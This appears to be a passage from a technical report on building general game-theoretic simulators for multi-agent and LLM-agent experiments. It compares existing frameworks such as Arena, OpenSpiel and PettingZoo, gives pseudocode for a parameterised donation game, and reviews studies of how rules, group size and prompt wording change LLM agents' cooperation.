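Lawlor and colleagues built their simulator, Arena, with the wider aim of having the same agents play several games in a row. An agent called the tournament master reads a specification of the games, rounds, agents and strategies, then creates the players and enters them in a register. For each game, it creates a game master, which invites players from the register, chosen at random or as a fixed set, and runs the rounds.

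Lawlor and colleagues build each game's rules by combining reusable components they call artifacts. These determine whether players can recognise each other, whether moves have an order, how many rounds there are, and whether payoffs arrive after each round or build up until the end.

Tournaments have their own axes. One is whether players can communicate between games. The games may come in an order players know, in an order they don't know, or at random. Players may keep a fixed set of strategies, or adapt through evolution or machine learning. Players can also keep their identities from game to game, so someone who cheats in a prisoner's dilemma may face the consequences in a later public goods game.

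Arena also separates the game from the strategy. Every strategy has one function that produces a choice and another that stores what happened, and takes the details of the game as parameters. Lawlor and colleagues used this separation to generalise BestPlay, the Minority Game strategy with the lookup table. Their version treats the recent winning moves as the digits of a number whose base is the number of options. If the third of three options has won three times in a row, the digits are 2, 2, 2. Read in base three, they make 26, which points to the last of the table's 27 entries.

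Some strategies are harder to separate from their games. Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move, but in a ten-player public goods game each player has nine partners. A programmer has to decide whether the player defects after one partner defects, after five do, or only after all nine do, and each choice is a different strategy.

The prototype had three games (the prisoner's dilemma, the Minority Game and a public goods game), along with reusable versions of BestPlay and tit-for-tat. All three games are usually simultaneous and non-spatial, so they didn't test the sequential or spatial options.

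Any change to an experiment also meant recompiling the code. Lawlor and colleagues planned to describe games, players and tournaments in text files instead, with a separate language for each. The language for games would cover the number of rounds and any time limits. They also planned to let agents enter and leave during a tournament, and to detect unofficial agreements that emerge among players.

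### OpenSpiel's trees

OpenSpiel treats every game as a tree but doesn't need to store the whole tree. A state object represents the current position, and the program works out the next position when somebody moves. At each state a function returns whose turn it is, so one loop can run chess, poker and the donation game.

Users can set some rules when they load a game. OpenSpiel's *open_spiel Documentation* (2026) shows how to load Kuhn poker, a very small poker game, with three players. It also describes a function that converts a simultaneous game into one where players take turns with hidden moves. Users can change the number of players only if the game's programmer made it a setting. OpenSpiel's *Available games* lists 2 to 10 players for the card game Goofspiel and two for the prisoner's dilemma. It also lists two for Kuhn poker, despite the three-player example, so the documentation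 isn't a reliable guide to what users can change.

The formal definition that Lanctot and colleagues use also requires a lowest and a highest possible payoff. A donation game with a 90% chance of another round has no highest total payoff, because it can last any number of rounds. A simulator can fix this by stopping the game after 100 rounds, a limit that only about one game in 34,000 would reach. But if the players know the limit, round 100 becomes a known last round, so the simulator should not show it to them.

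Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, put a layer between OpenSpiel and LLM agents. One adapter converts the library's positions and moves into a common format, and another turns that format into text. This let them describe the same game in different words. In one version of tic-tac-toe, which has the same game tree as the ordinary game, players take turns claiming numbers from 6 to 14, and the first to hold three that add up to 30 wins.

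Against an opponent that played perfectly, GPT-5 nano chose an optimal move 88% of the time in the ordinary game and 79% in the number version. GPT-OSS 120B's rate fell from 90% to 78%, while GPT-5 mini's rose from 92% to 97%. These differences are large enough to matter when comparing models, though Rada and Lisý conclude that performance was mostly stable across descriptions.

The agents also sometimes gave answers that the program couldn't use. In 100 games of ordinary tic-tac-toe against an imperfect search program, GPT-OSS 120B forfeited 23 through illegal or unreadable moves. A simulator for LLM agents needs a rule for such answers, much as Arena has a rule for settling a round when a timer expires.

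### PettingZoo's cycle

Before *PettingZoo* (Terry, Black and colleagues, 2020), most software for training several agents together collected one action from every agent at each step. Terry, Black and colleagues identify two problems with this design. In a turn-based game such as chess, the waiting player has to submit a dummy move. And when agents join or die, the lists of actions and rewards change length, which the learning code has to handle.

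PettingZoo instead goes through the agents one at a time. The current agent receives an observation and the reward it has collected since its last turn, and then acts. The game updates and selects the next agent, so the order can change during play, as when a card reverses the direction in Uno. PettingZoo's *AEC API* supports text moves and agents that appear or disappear. An agent that leaves gets one last empty turn so that it receives its final reward.

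Terry and colleagues prove that this model and the partially observable stochastic game can each represent any game the other can. The choice between them therefore depends on how convenient each is and what mistakes it tends to cause. Terry and colleagues describe two such mistakes in existing software.

In Cleanup, agents collect apples and fire beams to clean a river so that more apples grow. Agents are supposed to act simultaneously, but when two fired in the same step, the program fired agent 1's beam first, and nobody noticed for years. The order could change the result because a beam stops at the first dirty tile. If agent 1's beam cleaned the near tile, agent 2's beam could go on to clean the far one. Swapping the agents' labels left the far tile dirty, although the positions and moves were the same.

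In the other game, eight agents hunted thirty randomly moving targets. The hunters moved first, then the targets, and then the program checked for captures. A hunter could therefore surround a target and get nothing, or get a reward because a target had wandered into a trap. After Terry and colleagues changed two lines of code to remove the part of the reward that came from the targets' random moves, one learning method earned 22% more reward on average and another 16% more.

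Terry and colleagues argue that having agents act one at a time prevents errors like the one in Cleanup, because each agent sees an up-to-date position. But in a game that is meant to be simultaneous, letting later players see earlier moves changes the rules. If a program applied each move in the donation game immediately, the second player would see the first player's choice, and seeing it was enough to raise cooperation in Ghidoni and Suetens's experiment. The program has to hold all moves until everyone has chosen.

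Besides its one-at-a-time interface, PettingZoo has an interface for simultaneous moves. PettingZoo's *Parallel API* says that a converter can switch between the two, as long as a one-at-a-time game updates only once, at the end of each cycle. A donation game that stores moves until the end of the cycle meets this condition, but chess doesn't. Terry and colleagues say that the one-at-a-time interface becomes slow with many more than 10,000 agents.

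### Worlds and game masters

In Melting Pot and Concordia, both from Google DeepMind, the axes are harder to separate.

Melting Pot tests learning agents in small two-dimensional worlds, where they walk around and see only what is nearby. They interact with whoever is close, so the topology changes as they move. They can recognise each other only in worlds where they look different. Adding a player crowds the map, and enlarging the map to compensate changes the distances, so an experimenter cannot change only the number of players.

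Concordia borrows its structure from tabletop role-playing games. Players describe in ordinary language what they want to do, and a game master, usually a language model, decides what happens. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google DeepMind Releases Concordia Library v2.0* announced the current version after a NeurIPS 2024 contest that used Concordia. Arena's game master, by contrast, runs rounds under fixed rules and doesn't interpret what players mean.

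With free text, a designer can introduce promises, gossip or a third player by describing them, with little or no new code for the rules. But the rules then depend partly on the game master's judgement. Suppose it has to decide whether "I'll help her a little this time" counts as cooperating, and it gets 2% of such decisions wrong. A ten-round game between two players needs 20 decisions, so about a third of games would contain at least one error. If one player uses grim trigger, misreading the other's cooperation as defection ends cooperation for good. A designer can avoid most of these errors by giving players a fixed choice of moves alongside free conversation, and letting ordinary code calculate the payoffs.

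### Two fixed player counts

FAIRGAME reads an experiment from a configuration file that sets the payoffs, actions, number of rounds or stopping rule, models, languages and personalities. The number of players was effectively fixed at two, because the payoff table, history and prompts were all designed for two-player games.

Huynh and colleagues rewrote these three parts to add a third player but kept the main loop, which asks every agent for a move, calculates payoffs and records the round. The number of players is now a variable in the payoff formula and in the prompts' worked examples, so a ten-player version should need far less work than the three-player one did. They ran only groups of three, however.

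QuantEcon, a Python library for economics, has a class for repeated games that takes a discount factor δ and a stage game with any number of players, but its method for finding equilibrium payoffs works only for two. The method calculates every pair of average payoffs that the players can sustain in subgame-perfect equilibrium without randomising their own moves, if they can see a shared random signal. For the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, this set contains only (0, 0) when δ is below 1/3, and includes (2, 2) when δ is at least 1/3.

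FAIRGAME's limit came from how the code was organised, but QuantEcon's has more to do with mathematics. The possible payoffs for two players form a flat region that a program can trace by its corners, but for three players they form a solid, which has harder geometry. The class also gives all players the same discount factor and the method assumes perfect monitoring, so neither differences in patience nor noisy signals can be represented. A simulator can run games that nobody can solve, so it should keep a limit like QuantEcon's out of the code that runs the game.

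### A game with every axis as a parameter

The following pseudocode defines the donation game using only settings. The first six settings cover Lawlor and colleagues' axes, and the rest cover features missing from their list.

```
donation_game = Game(
    players        = 2,
    order          = together,              # or in_turn, or random_turn
    payoff         = donate(b = 3, c = 1),  # a function of all moves
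    names          = permanent,             # or none, or changeable
    messages       = none,                  # who, when, at what price
    links          = everyone,              # or a list, or random_pairs

    separate_moves = false,                 # true: one move per neighbour
    reports        = exact,                 # what players see of past moves
    mistakes       = 0,                     # chance that a move goes wrong
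    another_round  = 0.9,                   # or a fixed number of rounds
    arrivals       = none,                  # who joins or leaves, and when
    told           = everything,            # which settings players know
    wording        = neutral                # how prompts describe the game
)
```

A single loop runs any game of this kind:

```
play(game, agents):
    state = game.start()
    while state is not finished:
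        for step in game.steps(state):
            views = { p: game.view(state, p)      for p in step }
            moves = { p: agents[p].choose(views[p]) for p in step }
            state.record(game.carry_out(moves))
        state.pay(game.payoff(state))
        state = game.next(state)
```

A step is a set of players who act at the same time. A round has one step if `order = together` and one step per player if `order = in_turn`. Sending messages is also a step. The `view` function applies the settings for names, reports, information and wording, and an agent receives only its output. This keeps the strategy separate from the game, as in Arena. The `carry_out` function adds mistakes and replaces unreadable answers with a default move. The `next` function determines whether the game continues and updates the list of players.

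In each step, the program builds every view before it records any move, so the order in which it asks the agents can't affect what they know. The payoff function receives all the moves together. If two players reach for the same apple, the designer has to write a rule for who gets it.

Grim trigger's thresholds from earlier sections can be used to test a simulator. At δ = 0.5, two grim-trigger players should each earn 4 points in total on average, and a permanent defector should earn 3 against grim trigger. At δ = 0.2, these averages should be 2.5 and 3. The table lists the δ at which cooperating and defecting should earn the same after each change.

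| Change to the donation game | Setting | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Bob sees Ann's move before choosing | `order = in_turn` | 0.33 |
| Cooperating costs 2 | `payoff = donate(b = 3, c = 2)` | 0.67 |
| Carol joins, and one donation gives both others 3 | `players = 3` | 0.17 |
| Ten strangers meet in random pairs | `players = 10, names = none, links = random_pairs` | 0.68 |
| Breaking a promise costs 0.5 | `messages = promises(penalty = 0.5)` | 0.20 |
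| A public report shows one cooperation in ten as a defection | `reports = public(false_alarms = 0.1)` | 0.41 |

Some settings have no effect or make no sense together, and the program should check for this before it starts. Hiding names does nothing in a two-player game, because each player knows who the other must be. Random pairing needs an even number of players, or a rule for the one left over. Another test is to swap two players' labels and rerun the same moves. In a symmetric game, their payoffs should swap too. This test would have exposed the hidden order in the faulty version of Cleanup.

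## Why a general simulator must represent the axes, and the objections

The argument for building every axis into a general simulator has four premises:

1. Play changes when a game moves along an axis.
2. The axes interact, so the effect of one rule depends on the others.
3. Agents will meet games whose rules nobody knew in advance.
4. A simulator holds constant every rule it cannot vary, and its users may not notice.

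If all four are true, a simulator that lacks an axis can mislead its users about games that differ on that axis, and running it more often won't reveal the mistake.

### A security dilemma, changed one rule at a time

The earlier evidence that play changes along single axes comes from many different games and laboratories. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, changed three rules of one game and kept the models the same. The game is a security dilemma, in which each side may attack purely out of fear that the other will. Two copies of a model simultaneously choose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. From best to worst, an agent's possible outcomes are attacking while the other does nothing, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacks. The prompt gives this ranking but no numerical payoffs. Every game ends within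 ten rounds, but the baseline prompt describes the number of rounds only as unknown.

Chupilkin then made one change at a time, adding a third agent, stating the exact number of rounds in the prompt, or adding a channel for public messages. Each of four models played 20 games of each version, 320 in total. The table shows how many games ended in an attack, which Chupilkin calls war.

| Model | Baseline | Three agents | Known length | Messages |
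|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All games | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |
| Share of agents that attacked | 49% | 62% | 83% | 26% |

Some of the rise in war with three agents occurs simply because there is one more agent that might attack. If agents attack independently and 35% of pairs stay at peace, each agent holds back with probability √0.35, or about 0.59, so all three hold back only 21% of the time. War would then occur in 79% of games, close to the 81.3% that Chupilkin found.

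But this calculation treats four very different models as one average player. Sonnet never attacked in the baseline, so adding another Sonnet should make no difference. Calculated separately for each model, the predictions average 71%. Most of the remaining 10 points come from Sonnet, which went to war in six of its 20 three-agent games. The third agent therefore changed how at least one model played.

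Knowing the length had the largest effect, although the games could last ten rounds in every version. Many agents explained their attacks by backward induction, and 60 of the 80 wars began in round 1. The ranking of outcomes alone doesn't imply that agents should attack early, because an attack ends the game and the attacker gives up the later rounds. If the four outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, an agent that attacks in round 9 gets 4, while one that waits gets 3 and then at least 2 in round 10. Peace until the last round is then an equilibrium. If the best outcome is worth 10 instead of 4, attacking in round 9 is worthwhile, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. Chupilkin left out the numbers so that the results wouldn't depend on a particular scale, but the theoretical prediction depends on them.

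When agents could send messages, wars in round 1 fell from 51 to 33, which accounts for the whole reduction. Agents could not read each other's messages until round 2, so the prospect of talking, or the changed prompt, must have restrained them.

Some axes have little effect in some games. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) had 41 open-weight models play six games that mix individual and group interests. The models came close to the best joint outcome 64% of the time in a game where everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort, and 0.5% of the time in a game where agents draw on a shared resource. Group size had no credible effect over the narrow range they tested.

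### Rules that matter only in combination

Chupilkin never changed two rules at once, so the experiment can't show whether they interact. Kundu and colleagues also varied one aspect of their similarity experiment at a time, to avoid a "combinatorial explosion of experiments". In the donation game, the threshold for cooperation is 0.33 for two players who know each other. Hiding their names doesn't change it, and neither does adding eight players who meet in random pairs under a public record. Making both changes and keeping no record raises it to 0.68, so testing each change separately would miss their combined effect. Interactions can also reverse an effect. For example, updating players one at a time destroyed cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma on a grid but helped it in the snowdrift game.

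Detecting interactions requires experiments that combine rules. Bhandary and colleagues crossed their communication features with six starting levels of a shared resource, which gave 96 combinations. Because LLM calls are expensive, they ran each combination once. Averages over many combinations are informative, but one run is not enough to separate the effect of a single combination from chance.

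*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design with more repetition. It runs 100 ten-round games per model for each of 48 combinations of four types of two-player game, six cover stories, and play with or without messages. All four types use the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and differ only in which outcome gets which number. The design can therefore show whether messages help more in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma, because the payoff scale is the same in both.

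### Games that nobody chose in advance

Lawlor and colleagues argued for a general simulator because people face a variety of situations. Software agents that trade or negotiate for someone also face varied situations, and their owner can't list every game they will meet. An evaluator can imitate this variety by generating new games.

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that generates two-player zero-sum card games with betting and hidden cards. In one game, each player gets three of eight cards, may pay to peek at one of the opponent's cards, and loses points for holding kings. The researchers tried 12,351 random designs, kept the 2,000 that passed checks such as whether both seats had a fair chance, and picked 50 that differed from each other as much as possible. Twelve models then played more than 40,000 matches. The two models in a match played each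 deal twice, once in each seat.

Their five axes measure what a game demands of a player and don't describe its rules:

- how many different situations a player can face
- how much the best move depends on later play and unseen cards
- how much it depends on the opponent
- how much a player gains by taking their own cards into account
- how much a slightly wrong move costs

The researchers measured all five by having simple programs play the games, without using any LLM results.

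The 50 games are nearly identical on the six axes Lawlor and colleagues list. All have two players, zero-sum payoffs, an unknown opponent, no messages and no network, though some have betting in turns and others have simultaneous rounds. Yet the models' relative strengths changed from game to game. After correcting for chance, this variation was about a third as large as the overall differences between models. Without the weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, it was about two-thirds as large, though that estimate is uncertain. The six axes therefore don't capture everything that affects results.

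The ranking also depended on how the researchers scored the matches. They ranked models by chips won, which they had prompted the models to maximise. Counting wins instead gave a somewhat different order (a rank correlation of 0.77), because it favoured models that often won by small amounts. To compare the two rankings, a simulator must store how many chips each model won in a match, not only which model won.

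Other results seem to weaken the case for varying the rules. Shadarevian and colleagues used the original 50 games to predict each model's strength on ten newly generated games before any model had played them. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.96. The ranking also carried over to six games of other kinds, including a market and a negotiation that were not zero-sum, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.88. If rankings transfer this well, an evaluator who only wants to know which model plays best may need few games.

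However, a ranking doesn't show how a model will behave. In Chupilkin's experiment, no version reversed the order of the four models, from GPT-5 as the most warlike to Sonnet as the least. But Sonnet ranged from never attacking to attacking in every game, depending on the version. The GENSTRAT matches also lasted a single deal between two players, so they provide no evidence about larger groups or about agents that remember each other.

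### What a simulator leaves fixed

Every program holds some rules constant, and even careful designers can overlook which ones. Shadarevian and colleagues compared all 50 rulebooks with the program that ran the games, and found omissions or errors in 34. Some described an auction prize that let the winner swap or peek at a card, but didn't say that the card was random. Twelve misstated when a hidden cost was deducted, so a player could learn something from an opponent's stack that the rules said was still secret. The errors did little harm here, since no model moved by more than one rank when the games were rerun with corrected rules, but the researchers had to find the errors and rerun the games to know this.

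This premise doesn't show that every simulator must vary every rule. A two-player program isn't misleading if it states that its results are for two players. But a simulator that claims to be general needs to store a value for each axis and report it with every result, even if it accepts only one value so far. Users can then see which options are missing, and a programmer who wants to add a third player knows where to start.

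### A tree can already express everything

Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that any interaction between agents "can be captured as a strategic-form game", meaning a payoff table. If so, a general simulator needs no axes, since it could load any game as a table or a tree.

Existing models can represent these games, so no new one is needed. But a game tree stores the consequences of the rules, not the rules themselves. In the tree for a ten-round donation game, raising the cost of cooperating from 1 to 2 changes the payoffs at all of the 1,048,576 endings except the one where nobody ever cooperated. If the simulator has cost as a setting, a user can make the same change by editing one number.

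Messages make the problem worse because, as Hao and colleagues point out, an LLM agent can choose from an open-ended range of texts. Even messages of exactly ten words, from a vocabulary of 1,000, would need 10³⁰ branches. A program can avoid listing them by generating each position when play reaches it, as OpenSpiel does, but then it needs the rules written as code. Hao and colleagues sort research by players, strategies, payoffs and information, with information as a separate heading because a table of the other three doesn't cover what each agent privately knows.

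### 192 combinations

If we treat each axis's options as exclusive, Lawlor and colleagues' list allows 2 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 192 kinds of game. Testing a single model on 20 games of each kind would take 3,840 games, without varying the payoffs or the number of rounds.

The figure of 192 is a rough count. The options on the payoff axis overlap, because a zero-sum game can also award its payoffs as rankings. And when the same two players always face each other, identity and topology make no difference, which reduces the 192 kinds to 112.

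The work of building a general simulator depends on the number of options, and there are only 15. Writing a separate program for each kind of game could take up to 192 programs. The options in a general simulator must also work together. If every combination is allowed, 12 well-chosen combinations are enough to include every pair of options from different axes at least once. Testing those 12 would catch many programming errors, although measuring how the rules interact would take many more games.

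Researchers also don't have to run every condition a simulator can represent. Kumar and colleagues' follow-up experiment on teamwork had 240 possible conditions for each of 41 models. Running each condition five times would have taken 49,200 simulations, so they ran a sample of 17,388. When Shadarevian and colleagues ranked their models on random sets of 12 of the 50 games, the median correlation with the ranking on all 50 was 0.94. Sampling works less well when the question is about one rare combination, and no simulator removes that difficulty.

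### Specialised simulators

A program written for one kind of game can run much faster than a general one. Speed matters in evolutionary simulations, such as those in which Park and colleagues introduced at least ten million strategies. The simulator's speed matters much less for LLM agents, because a ten-round game between two agents needs at least 20 model calls, which take far longer than calculating the payoffs.

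A specialised simulator is also enough for a question that specifies the rules, such as which strategy wins a 200-round prisoner's dilemma tournament against a given field. Many questions that sound this specific leave out rules that affect the answer. For example, whether spatial structure helps cooperation depends on the payoffs and on how players update their strategies. Researchers can use a general simulator to find out which rules matter, then write fast code for the cases they care about. They can test both programs by running the same game in each, since the results should agree.

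### When wording matters more than rules

With LLM agents, the text of the prompt can change play more than the rules do. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Every prompt described the agent as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff, but the description was written as plain prose, a bullet list or a table. GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points more often with the prose than with the bullet list. No rule change in Chupilkin's experiment had as large an effect when averaged over the models.

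The effect depends on the model and on which part of the prompt changes. Changing the format made a difference of about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Ye and colleagues mostly found shifts below 10 points when they changed how the prompt recorded earlier rounds.

The cover story and the visible numbers can also affect play. Using published results for three models in four games, *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) calculates that agents cooperate about 31 points more when the prompt describes friends sharing than when it describes a business deal with the same payoffs. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) reports that adding explicit payoffs to a realistic scenario makes models play more selfishly. But when Kundu and colleagues multiplied all their payoffs by 3 and by 10, the models' decisions followed the same pattern as before. This is compatible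 with the large effects Han and colleagues found, because Han's biggest shifts came with small payoffs and Kundu and colleagues only raised theirs.

These results are a good reason to include wording among a simulator's settings, but the other settings are still necessary. Ye and colleagues could measure the effect of the format only because they kept the payoffs and the number of rounds the same. A simulator that keeps the rules separate from the text lets a researcher repeat a comparison under several wordings and check whether the result keeps the same direction. Repeating Chupilkin's four versions under three wordings would take 960 games instead of 320. Chupilkin objects that there is no natural population of prompts to sample from, and that a small change in wording may alter the experiment itself. Both points are fair, but they also make a result from a single prompt weak evidence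 about a rule. Using three prompts would at least show whether the result depends on the first one.

The wording of a game's description probably matters more in some games than in others. Shadarevian and colleagues corrected the rulebooks of their zero-sum games and the ranking hardly changed, since a good move in such a game stays good however the rulebook describes it. But an open-ended prisoner's dilemma has many equilibria, so a story about friends may be enough to move agents towards cooperation.

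### From games to deployment

Good play in a simulator may not predict what agents do in real work. Kumar and colleagues tested this by running teams of agents on each of the 41 models from their six games. Four teams in turn analysed a dataset and wrote a scientific report, sharing one budget for model calls. The researchers scored the reports from 0 to 1 in three ways, and the table shows how these scores related to a model's behaviour in each game. Each number is the difference in score associated with an increase of one standard deviation in the behaviour, after controlling for model size and general ability.

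| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort when the lowest effort sets the payoff | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Larger contributions to avert a shared loss | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| Larger withdrawals when one weak part ruins the product | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Larger contributions to a public good | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
| Taking more from a shared resource | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
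| Taking more when group members can fine each other | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |

Almost every behaviour predicts some aspect of report quality, but cooperative models do not consistently write better reports. Models that contributed more to the public good wrote less accurate and less complete reports. Only withdrawals were clearly negatively related to all three scores.

The evidence is also weaker than one would expect from 3,473 observations. Each model has a single profile across the games, so there are only 41 cases, and the analysis uses 11 characteristics of each model to explain them. The equation has no term for other differences between models, so it probably understates the uncertainty. The figure of +0.651 is implausibly large on a scale from 0 to 1, probably because the two shared-resource games produce similar behaviour and their large effects therefore mostly cancel. Kumar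 and colleagues describe the results as associations and don't claim that cooperative play causes better reports.

Even so, the games are quick enough to be useful for screening. A run of all six took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one scientific report.

The games also differed from the scientific task in several of the rules this report has described. In most of the games, ten agents in two groups chose at the same time, whereas in the task, teams of two or three worked in sequence, read what earlier teams had produced and could ask them to redo it. Researchers could use a simulator with settings for order, group size and messages to change the games one step at a time towards the task and see whether the predictions improve.
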